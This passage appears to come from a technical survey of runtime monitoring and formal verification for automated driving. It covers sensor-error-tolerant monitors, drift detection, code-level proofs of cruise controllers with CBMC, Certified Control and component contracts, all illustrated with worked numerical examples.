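The model monitor from the section on ModelPlex checks whether the vehicle follows its model, but its basic form needs exact measurements. In 2018, Mitsch and Platzer adapted it to sensors whose error is at most Δ. The new monitor checks whether the model can lead from a possible true state within Δ of the first reading to a state within Δ of the second.

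The car from that section shows what the formula looks like. It moves along a line, must keep its position *p* above zero, and receives a new velocity *v* in every cycle. Assume here that a cycle lasts exactly *T* seconds. Let *p̂* be the first position reading and *p̂*⁺ the next. The monitor needs some true position *p* with

|*p* − *p̂*| ≤ Δ and |*p* + *vT* − *p̂*⁺| ≤ Δ.

The first inequality places *p* within Δ of *p̂*, and the second places it within Δ of *p̂*⁺ − *vT*. Both can hold only if these two centres are at most 2Δ apart, so the unknown *p* disappears from the formula:

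|*p̂*⁺ − (*p̂* + *vT*)| ≤ 2Δ.

The controller's test must also change. The model check passes if at least one possible true position fits the readings, but a command is safe only if it is safe for every position that fits. Mitsch and Platzer require the controller to be "contraction-safe", meaning that if every position within Δ of the current reading is safe, every position within Δ of the next reading must be safe too.

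For the car, this means that the next reading must be above Δ. The true position may be Δ lower than the current reading, and the next reading may be Δ lower than the true position at that time. The controller's test therefore becomes *p̂* + *vT* > 3Δ, and the complete monitor is

*p̂* + *vT* > 3Δ ∧ |*p̂*⁺ − (*p̂* + *vT*)| ≤ 2Δ.

If the first reading is above Δ and every cycle passes, the true position is positive at every reading. The two conditions give *p̂*⁺ > 3Δ − 2Δ = Δ, and the true position is at most Δ below *p̂*⁺. Mitsch and Platzer prove the general version for any contraction-safe controller. The guarantee requires the sensor to stay within its stated error, and it covers only the moments of the readings. Keeping the position positive between readings also requires the car to follow the model.

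With Δ = 0.1 metres and *T* = 0.5 seconds, a car whose sensor reads 2 metres may approach zero at just under 3.4 m/s, or just under 4 m/s if the sensor is perfect. After a command of −3 m/s, the monitor accepts any reading from 0.3 to 0.7 metres. If the car's true starting position is 2 metres but it moves at −3.4 m/s, it ends at 0.3 metres, and the sensor can read anything from 0.2 to 0.4. The monitor therefore detects the wrong speed only when the reading is below 0.3.

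Three case studies simulated random sensor errors. In the train study, the monitor passed 98% of the steps it should have passed and missed no violations. In the study of one aircraft avoiding another, the monitor passed 81% of the steps it should have passed and again missed no violations. In the water tank study, the figure was 93%, but 6% of the monitor's passes were wrong.

The formulas can also become very long. The monitor for an obstacle-avoiding robot has 275 operators when it allows only for actuator disturbance and 10,980 when it allows for sensor error, partly because a simplification step timed out in the second case.

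### Catching a slow drift

Because this monitor compares only two readings at a time, small departures can add up. Mitsch and Platzer show that after *n* passing cycles, the true position can differ from the model's prediction by up to 2Δ(*n* + 1). With Δ = 0.1 metres, the difference can reach 2.2 metres after ten cycles.

Their remedy is to track the range of possible true positions that fit all the readings so far. In each cycle, the monitor shifts the range by the predicted movement and keeps only the part that fits the new reading. The table shows a car that should be standing still but rolls back 15 centimetres per cycle.

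| Time (s) | Reading (m) | Positions that fit this reading (m) | Positions that fit all readings (m) | Pairwise check | Running range |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0 | 2.00 | 1.90 to 2.10 | 1.90 to 2.10 | – | – |
| 0.5 | 1.85 | 1.75 to 1.95 | 1.90 to 1.95 | pass | pass |
| 1.0 | 1.70 | 1.60 to 1.80 | none | pass | **fail** |

The pairwise check would still protect the car, because the controller's test fails once the reading falls to 0.3 metres. The running range, though, detects the rolling after one second, with 1.7 metres to spare. It can also let the controller use a smaller safety margin as the range narrows. But if the plant doesn't follow commands exactly, the range has to widen every cycle to allow for the disturbance.

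### Constant offsets and random errors

A sensor's error usually has a constant part, such as a calibration error, and a random part that changes with every reading. *Stream-based Online and Offline Monitoring under Measurement Noise* (Finkbeiner, Fränzle and colleagues, 2026) represents the two parts by separate symbols in a monitoring language called RLola. When a formula takes the difference between two readings from the same sensor, the constant part cancels.

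If 8 of the 10 centimetres of error in the car example are a constant offset, the change between two readings can differ from the predicted movement by at most 4 centimetres instead of 20. The pairwise check would then catch the rolling car in the first cycle. A monitor that replaces each reading with an interval can't catch it that early, because subtracting two intervals adds their errors.

A constant sensor offset also links rows that are far apart in a log, because the same error affects all of them. Suppose a car must stay within 50 centimetres of the lane centre, and its sensor has an unknown constant offset of up to 10 centimetres and no random error. The sensor reads 52 centimetres to the left and, later, 52 centimetres to the right. Either reading alone could come from a car within the limit. For the car to have been within the limit both times, the offset would have to be at least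 2 centimetres to the left for the first reading and at least 2 centimetres to the right for the second. A constant offset cannot be both, so the car must have broken the limit at least once.

RLola's offline version finds such contradictions by using a solver to search for one set of errors that would make every row safe. The online version discards old equations to keep its memory use constant, so it can miss them. It raises an alarm when more than a chosen share of the possible values lies beyond the limit. With the 65% share used in the paper's example, it would raise no alarm in the lane example, where only 60% of each reading's range lies beyond the limit. The share is a probability only if all errors in the range are equally likely.

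With several sensors, the set of possible states is often a zonotope, a symmetrical shape that becomes more complicated with each new independent error. To save memory, the monitor regularly replaces it with a simpler shape that contains it. The simpler shape can't hide a violation, but its extra space causes false alarms. In *Predictive Zonotope Reduction*, Krsmanović, Kohn and colleagues (2026) choose among four simplification methods by predicting which will keep the shape smallest over the next few readings. On a simulated robot arm, this produced significantly fewer false alarms than using one method throughout.

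### Late streams and missing columns

Readings from different sensors rarely arrive at the same moment. In RTLola, as Schwenger explains, a formula that combines two streams normally runs only when both deliver a new value together. Engineers have to specify explicitly that the monitor should use the latest value instead. If a sensor takes ten readings per second, that value can be 0.1 seconds old, and at a closing speed of 10 m/s the distance shrinks by 1 metre in that time.

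Multiplying a timing error by the signal's maximum rate of change converts it into a measurement error, which the methods above can handle. In the example with the late gap column, the monitor would require a recorded gap of 37 metres. If the delay is constant, an engineer can also shift one stream until an event that appears in both, such as hard braking, lines up.

A slow monitor adds its own delay. *SENTIL* reports that a monitor based on RTAMT took 47 milliseconds to process a reading from a stream of 500 per second. The monitor had to reduce the stream to 20 readings per second, so its verdicts could use data that was 50 milliseconds old.

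The time between rows also needs a check, because lost records can make it longer than the proof allows. Schwenger gives the example of an alarm that goes off when a barometer delivers fewer than 9 or more than 11 readings per second. In Ishii's setup, Autoware could take up to 0.06 seconds between control steps, but *T* was set to 0.03 seconds, the longest step observed. A monitor for new drives should check that no step takes longer than *T*.

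The best remedy for a missing variable is to log it, as Ishii did with the waypoint's speed. Planning the logging early helps. On an experimental aircraft of the German Aerospace Center, engineers placed the monitor next to the logging component because all the relevant data already passed through that component.

If the variable can't be recovered, the monitor can check the whole range of values it could have had. For example, if the front car's speed is known only to be between 18 and 22 m/s, a gap of 45 metres passes and a gap of 25 metres fails at every speed in that range. A gap of 40 metres passes at some of those speeds and fails at others, so the monitor should return "unknown".

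### Margins that hold with a chosen probability

The methods above need a firm limit on the error. A neural network that estimates distances from camera images has no such limit, because its errors are occasionally large. Hoxha and colleagues therefore use a statistical method called conformal calibration to calculate the margin for their camera-based monitor.

In the simplest version, an engineer runs the monitor on 99 recordings with known true values and uses the 95th-smallest error as the margin. For a new recording from the same conditions, the error has at least a 95% probability of staying within the margin. If the required gap is 35 metres and the margin is 0.8 metres, the estimated gap has to be at least 35.8 metres. A margin calculated from daytime recordings may not hold at night.

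Many rules cover a period of time, such as the last ten seconds. Hoxha and colleagues tried predicting only the current values and having the monitor store the earlier ones. In a test with pedestrians at a crossroads, this gave tighter margins for short periods than predicting the scores for the whole period directly. For long periods, direct prediction gave margins up to four times tighter.

A rule can also include a probability. In an example from *SENTIL*, a vehicle at a busy intersection stayed within its lateral limit of 0.3 metres, so it would have passed a fixed rule. But its estimated probability of avoiding a collision had fallen to 0.94, below the required 0.99. An alarm based on this probability is only as reliable as the model that estimates it.

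### Diagnosing a reported violation

A failed check can come from the controller, the vehicle, the parameters, a sensor or the log. Suppose the position reading for the car on the line is 2.0 metres and the car receives a command of −3 m/s. The next reading is 0.2 metres instead of the predicted 0.5. The monitor reports a violation because the difference of 0.3 metres exceeds the permitted 0.2.

The command passes the controller's test because 2.0 − 1.5 = 0.5, which is greater than 0.3, so the controller is not at fault if the log is correct. The table lists evidence for the other explanations.

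| Cause | What the log would show |
|---|---|
| Logging fault | The rows are 0.6 seconds apart instead of 0.5, so the model does predict 0.2 metres. |
| Sensor error | Other sensors show a speed of −3 m/s, and the next position reading is back on the predicted course. |
| Vehicle outside the model | Independent sensors confirm −3.6 m/s, but only under certain conditions, such as on a slope. |
| Wrong parameter | The car moves 20% too far in every drive, and changing one value, such as the wheel radius, corrects all the rows. |

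Timestamps are the easiest to check, so it makes sense to start with them. In a simulation, repeating the run can also help, as it did for many of Ishii's failed AWSIM tasks.

A single log row is often not enough to distinguish a sensor error from a real departure, but a longer stretch usually is. A sensor error within its limits never shifts the position by more than 10 centimetres, while an extra speed of 0.6 m/s adds 30 centimetres every half-second cycle. If the sensor may be faulty, a second one is needed. Schwenger describes a monitor that raises an alarm when two speed sensors disagree three times in a row, so that a single bad reading doesn't trigger it. Another check compares the satellite position with one calculated from measured accelerations.

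An engineer can check for a controller error by rerunning the controller's test on the recorded inputs. If the command fails the test with the state the controller received, the controller is at fault. If it passes with that state but fails with the corrected state, the controller acted properly on bad data.

A wrong parameter is easy to confuse with a wrong model, because in either case an engineer can often find a new value that makes one log pass. To tell them apart, the engineer can estimate the new value from some of the drives and test it on others. If the value works only on wet roads or with a full load, the model is missing an effect that depends on road conditions or load.

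Some cases remain unexplained because the log doesn't contain enough information. The acceleration outliers in Ishii's logs exceed the limit on the controller's output, so they could come from a fault in the software or in the recording, but Ishii doesn't identify the cause. Comparing the command before and after the limit is applied would narrow down the cause, but only if the log contained both values. Full records are often too large to keep, so Schwenger recommends also using the monitor's intermediate results, such as the difference between two sensors, when investigating a fault after a run.

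## What static proof and runtime monitoring each cover

A static proof covers every run of a model, while a monitor checks the actual vehicle but only during the runs that take place. Most of the proofs described so far are about a model of the controller, so someone still has to show that the software behaves like the model. Static verification is strongest when it covers the software itself.

### Proving a cruise controller's code

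Nenchev, Imrie and colleagues (2025), in *Compositional code-level safety verification for automated driving controllers*, checked the C++ code of seven controllers, four of them for adaptive cruise control. The car had to stay at least 5 metres behind the car ahead, with a time headway (the gap divided by its own speed) of at least 0.8 seconds.

A car can meet this requirement at one moment and still be unable to keep meeting it. Suppose a car at 30 m/s is 24 metres behind one at 10 m/s, so its time headway is exactly 0.8 seconds. Even if it brakes at 4 m/s², the hardest braking in the study, its headway falls to 0.69 seconds after 0.2 seconds. The team therefore first computed a safe set, which contains only states from which some sequence of commands can meet the requirement forever, whatever the front car does within stated limits.

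They then used CBMC, a bounded model checker for C programs. It treats a program's inputs as unknowns and searches for values that make a stated condition fail. The check works as follows:

1. CBMC may choose any state in the safe set and any permitted acceleration of the front car.
2. The controller's code computes a command for that state.
3. The equations of motion give the state 0.2 seconds later.
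4. The new state must also be in the safe set.

If no choice in step 1 makes step 4 fail, the safe set is an invariant, meaning the car never leaves it. CBMC therefore only has to check one step instead of a whole drive. It also checks for ordinary programming errors, such as integer overflows and invalid pointers.

The largest cruise controller was a model predictive controller with 5,521 lines of code, and CBMC proved it safe in 6.1 minutes. CBMC found a fault in each of the others, after 3 minutes in a 10-line proportional controller and after 5.1 minutes in the Intelligent Driver Model, which also controlled the traffic in the highway experiments. In every counterexample, the front car braked as hard as the model allowed and the controller braked too gently. The front car could then force the follower below its minimum distance, though not necessarily into a crash.

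The fourth cruise controller was a small neural network, for which CBMC produced no result within its one-hour limit. The team then split the task. CBMC checked the real network in two chosen states, and checked the surrounding code with a three-neuron network in place of the real one. Marabou, a verifier for neural networks, checked the real network over the whole safe set. Together these checks took 21.4 minutes and found a fault. Passing these separate checks would be weaker evidence than the first result, because CBMC runs the real network and its surrounding code together in only two states.

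Of the three lane-keeping controllers, again only the model predictive one passed. One of the others passed after the team doubled a tuning parameter.

The proofs cover only chosen ranges of speed (1 to 130 km/h, which excludes stationary traffic) and gap (up to 200 metres). They fix the driver's desired speed at 130 km/h and desired headway at 1.8 seconds, so other settings need separate checks. CBMC unrolls loops up to 1,000 times, which was enough for this code. The proofs also assume perfect sensing and a front car that never brakes harder than 2 m/s².

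A tool generated the 5,521 lines from 348 separate control laws, so they are probably more regular than most production software. More varied code has been harder to check. *Benchmarking Software Model Checkers on Automotive Code* (Westhofen, Berger and Katoen, 2020) tested model checkers on automotive C code that used floating-point numbers heavily. Open-source tools covered at most 20% of the requirements, CBMC with an added induction method gave results for 63%, and a commercial tool covered 80%.

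### When the vehicle leaves the model

The same code can be safe in one car and unsafe in another. In *One Stack, Diverse Vehicles*, Nenchev (2025) repeated the cruise control check for three vehicle configurations. The predictive controller passed on the first two, where commands took effect after 0.2 and 0.1 seconds, and failed on the third, where they took 0.4 seconds. Nenchev attributes the failure to the longer delay, but the third vehicle also responded most weakly to commands, so the delay may not be the only cause. A neural network controller passed only on the second vehicle, which had the shortest delay.

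Luckcuck (2021), in *Using Formal Methods for Autonomous Systems*, calls the difference between design-time models and the real world the "reality gap". The 2 m/s² limit on the front car's braking shows how large this gap can be. When both cars are travelling at 130 km/h, a headway of 1.8 seconds is 65 metres. If the front car makes an emergency stop at 8 m/s², it travels another 81.5 metres, which gives the follower 146.5 metres. The follower needs 163 metres to stop at 4 m/s², so even if it brakes at once, it hits the stopped car at about 41 km/h. The theorem about the code is still true, but it doesn't apply here because the front car braked harder than the limit.

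### What a monitor adds

A monitor can test assumptions that a proof only states. This matters most when the controller is correct but the vehicle doesn't behave as expected. In the simulated waypoint drives, for example, the car's motion failed the monitor's checks far more often than the controllers' commands did, and a proof of the controllers' code would not have revealed the motion failures.

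Monitoring also works for software that is too large or irregular to verify. For example, Ishii could check Autoware's speed commands without a model of the program that computed them.

Nenchev and colleagues point out that the safe sets they use for static proof can also act as runtime monitors. The most complicated set for cruise control has 546 linear inequalities, few enough for an onboard computer to check in every cycle. A controller that failed the proof could then still drive under supervision, as in Simplex.

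The table compares the proof of the predictive cruise controller with two monitors from earlier sections: Ishii's offline check of Autoware logs and the online waypoint monitor by Bohrer and colleagues.

| | Proof of cruise controller code | Offline check of Autoware logs | Online waypoint monitor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Runs covered | Every run within the stated ranges | Recorded simulated drives | Each drive, while the monitor runs |
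| Assumptions | Perfect sensing; the car and the front car stay within the model | Accurate logs; the car moves as modelled between commands | True sensor readings, working actuators and a safe plan |
| When it finds a fault | Before release | After the drive | Bad command: before it takes effect. Unexpected motion: at the next measurement |
| Cost before driving | A vehicle model; up to 6 minutes per safe set; 6.1 minutes for the code | Two proofs in KeYmaera X; a change to Autoware's logging | Two proofs with 868 user interactions in total |
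| Cost while driving | None | Logging | A check in every control cycle |
| What users must trust | CBMC, the safe-set software and the compiler | KeYmaera X, its arithmetic solver and an unverified script | Two proof assistants' cores, an arithmetic solver and some supporting software |
| After a violation | Developers receive a counterexample and repair the code | An engineer investigates the log | The fallback brakes |

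VeriPhy extends the proof for the online monitor to machine code, so less software has to be trusted without proof. For some neural networks, engineers can either verify the network in advance or monitor it on the road. Both options assume that the sensor readings are accurate.

### Why a simple monitor may not be enough

In a real car, the gap to the next vehicle often comes from perception software built on large neural networks. Jackson, Richmond and colleagues (2021), in *Certified Control*, argue that a conventional monitor for such a car needs three properties that it is unlikely to have together:

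- **Verifiable:** it is small and simple enough to prove correct or test exhaustively.
- **Tolerant:** it intervenes only when the proposed action is dangerous.
- **Sensitive:** it keeps the car safe in a wide range of typical conditions, instead of only making collisions less severe.

The first property matters because verifying large programs takes a lot of work. The proof of seL4, an operating system kernel of about 10,000 lines, took 25 to 30 person-years and about 200,000 lines of handwritten proof.

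A monitor that is both sensitive and tolerant has to distinguish dangerous objects from harmless ones. A simple monitor can be sensitive if it never lets the car move, or tolerant if it never intervenes. Suppose a simple monitor receives data from a lidar, a sensor that measures distances with laser beams, and brakes whenever a tenth of the beams hit something nearby. It would brake for heavy snow and miss a motorcycle that blocks fewer beams. Filtering out the snow first requires more complex software, which someone then has to verify.

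Existing systems show the same trade-off. Jackson and colleagues consider automatic emergency braking not sensitive enough, because it may act too late to prevent a collision. A monitor for Responsibility-Sensitive Safety can be both tolerant and sensitive, but it is hard to verify because it relies on the car's full perception system. The waypoint monitor avoids the problem by leaving obstacles to the planner.

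### Making the controller supply the evidence

*Certified Control* relies on the fact that checking an answer is often easier than finding it. The controller sends the monitor a certificate containing the proposed action and the sensor readings that show the action is safe. The sensors sign their readings cryptographically, so the controller can select readings but can't invent them.

To continue ahead, the controller must show that the lane is clear up to the car's stopping distance. It removes the lidar points that it classifies as snow and sends enough of the others to cover the lane. The monitor then checks that

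- every point is at least the stopping distance away,
- the points extend to all edges of the lane, and
- neighbouring points are close enough together.

A beam that reaches a distant point has met nothing on the way. If the beams are at most 10 centimetres apart horizontally and vertically, any closer object more than 10 centimetres wide and tall must block at least one of them. If the controller mistakes a branch for snow and removes its points, the removal leaves a gap in the pattern, and the monitor rejects the certificate.

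The monitor has 32 lines of code, and the controller's side has 2,162. Two general-purpose libraries account for 2,064 of the controller side's lines, but a conventional monitor that filtered snow in the same way would need that code too. Jackson and colleagues proved the monitor's code correct by hand and used a solver to check the geometric argument for rows of up to about 100 points.

The tests used a one-tenth-scale race car. With confetti as snow, the monitor accepted certificates when the way ahead was clear. When the controller was set to filter out plastic cables, which stood in for fallen branches, the monitor rejected the certificate and prevented the car from driving on. The number of trials isn't reported, so the tests demonstrate the idea but don't measure its reliability. The lidar version did not yet include signed readings.

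Another certificate covers lane markings. Its monitor checks that the proposed lane lines are parallel and the right distance apart, and that the camera image contains matching marks. On recorded drives with openpilot, an open-source driver-assistance system, the monitor caught several wrong lane lines, all of which openpilot corrected within a few seconds. The check also failed when paint had faded or other cars hid the lines.

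The approach reduces the amount of software that users must trust, but they must still trust the sensors and actuators. The lidar check can miss a tall, thin pole, and it can't distinguish a paper bag from a rock. Each certificate also describes a single moment, so something could still move into the lane afterward. If a fault in the controller produces a bad certificate, the monitor intervenes even on an empty road.

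### Detecting a danger in time

A correct alarm is useful only if a safe action is still available. In the 130 km/h example, a monitor could detect the front car's emergency stop immediately, but braking would still not prevent the crash.

Any delay makes this worse. If a car at speed *v* begins to brake at rate *b* after a delay τ, its stopping distance is

*v*τ + *v*²/(2*b*).

At 20 m/s with braking of 4.6 m/s², the car stops in 43.5 metres if there is no delay. With a stationary obstacle 50 metres ahead, it can afford a delay of at most 0.33 seconds. Some delays from the published systems show how quickly that time runs out:

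- The camera check in *Certified Control* took about 0.18 seconds on a laptop. The car travels 3.6 metres in that time and stops 2.9 metres before the obstacle.
- If the brakes take another 0.4 seconds to respond, as in Nenchev's third vehicle, the total delay is 0.58 seconds. The car needs 55.1 metres and hits the obstacle at 6.8 m/s.
- If the controller fails and sends no certificate, the camera monitor waits 0.8 seconds before it orders a stop. Even with brakes that respond instantly, the car hits the obstacle at 9.3 m/s.

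Waiting for more readings to confirm a bad one adds to the delay. A monitor that requires three bad readings in a row, at ten readings per second, reacts 0.2 seconds after the first one, and a car travelling at 20 metres per second covers 4 metres in that time.

Engineers can include the delay in the monitored condition. With a delay of 0.58 seconds, the alarm in this example has to come at 55.1 metres instead of 43.5, which will make false alarms more common. False alarms matter because the fallback has its own risks. Jackson and colleagues consider emergency braking on a clear highway unacceptable and handing control to a human driver problematic, because people's attention fades when they only supervise.

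### Contracts that show which part failed

An alarm about the whole car doesn't show which component to repair. Goyal, Griggio and Tonetta, in *Leveraging Contracts for Failure Monitoring and Identification in Automated Driving Systems*, used a proof about the design to choose what to monitor in each component. They tested InterFuser, a driving program based on neural networks, on a three-lane highway in the simulator CARLA. Simulation is a reasonable place to look for such faults. Luckcuck cites a study of a robot's field tests in which even a simple simulation could reproduce all but one of 33 bugs.

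A contract states what a component guarantees as long as its assumptions hold. The contract for the whole system was that the car never crashes into a vehicle in front. The main contracts below it were:

- **Perception:** the program places other cars in the correct lane, overestimates no gap by more than 2 metres, and recognises that a car ahead is ahead.
- **Control:** the car brakes when the estimated gap is at most 1 metre longer than its braking distance.
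- **Surroundings:** other cars don't suddenly leave it with less than its braking distance.

A model checker verified within seconds that these contracts together rule out a crash. With an earlier version of the contracts, it had found a case in which the gap went from safe to too short in a single time step, so the team added the contract about sudden changes in the surroundings.

The 288 simulated drives contained 62 crashes. For each crash, Goyal and colleagues examined the uninterrupted period of danger leading up to it. The perception contract failed in 58 of these periods and the control contract in 52, and both failed before most crashes.

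The team also used the results to revise the contracts. If a component breaks its contract but the car behaves acceptably, an engineer has to decide whether the component is faulty or the contract is too strict. If a component fails often, the engineer can divide it into smaller parts. The team split control into a planner, which estimates how far the car can safely drive, and a part that decides when to brake. The planner failed before 50 crashes and the braking part before 45. These failures were especially common when another car was only partly in the lane.

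In three crashes, none of the car's contracts failed, which the proof should have made impossible. This contradiction exposed an error in the monitoring setup. Another car had hit InterFuser's car from behind and dragged it along, and the simulator check had wrongly counted this as a frontal crash.

No contract about the surroundings failed during the periods of danger, and Goyal and colleagues conclude that their assumptions about other traffic were correct. But the contract about sudden changes applies only before the danger begins, so it couldn't fail during those periods. It failed at some point in 146 of the 288 drives. Some of the crashes may therefore have started with another car cutting in too closely.

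The gap was still longer than the braking distance at any point in the period of danger in only one of the 62 crashes. By this measure, an alarm at the start of that period would have been too late in the other 61, though the measure is pessimistic because it treats the car ahead as stationary. It also makes a better result unlikely, because the period of danger begins when the gap is only 1 metre longer than the braking distance, and a car at 20 m/s covers that metre in 0.05 seconds.

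An earlier alarm would require better perception. InterFuser only detects objects up to 20 metres ahead, and at the study's braking rate of 4.6 m/s², a car can stop within that distance only if it is travelling at 49 km/h or less. At highway speeds, a monitor that relies on the same perception would detect a stationary car too late to stop, even with no processing delay.
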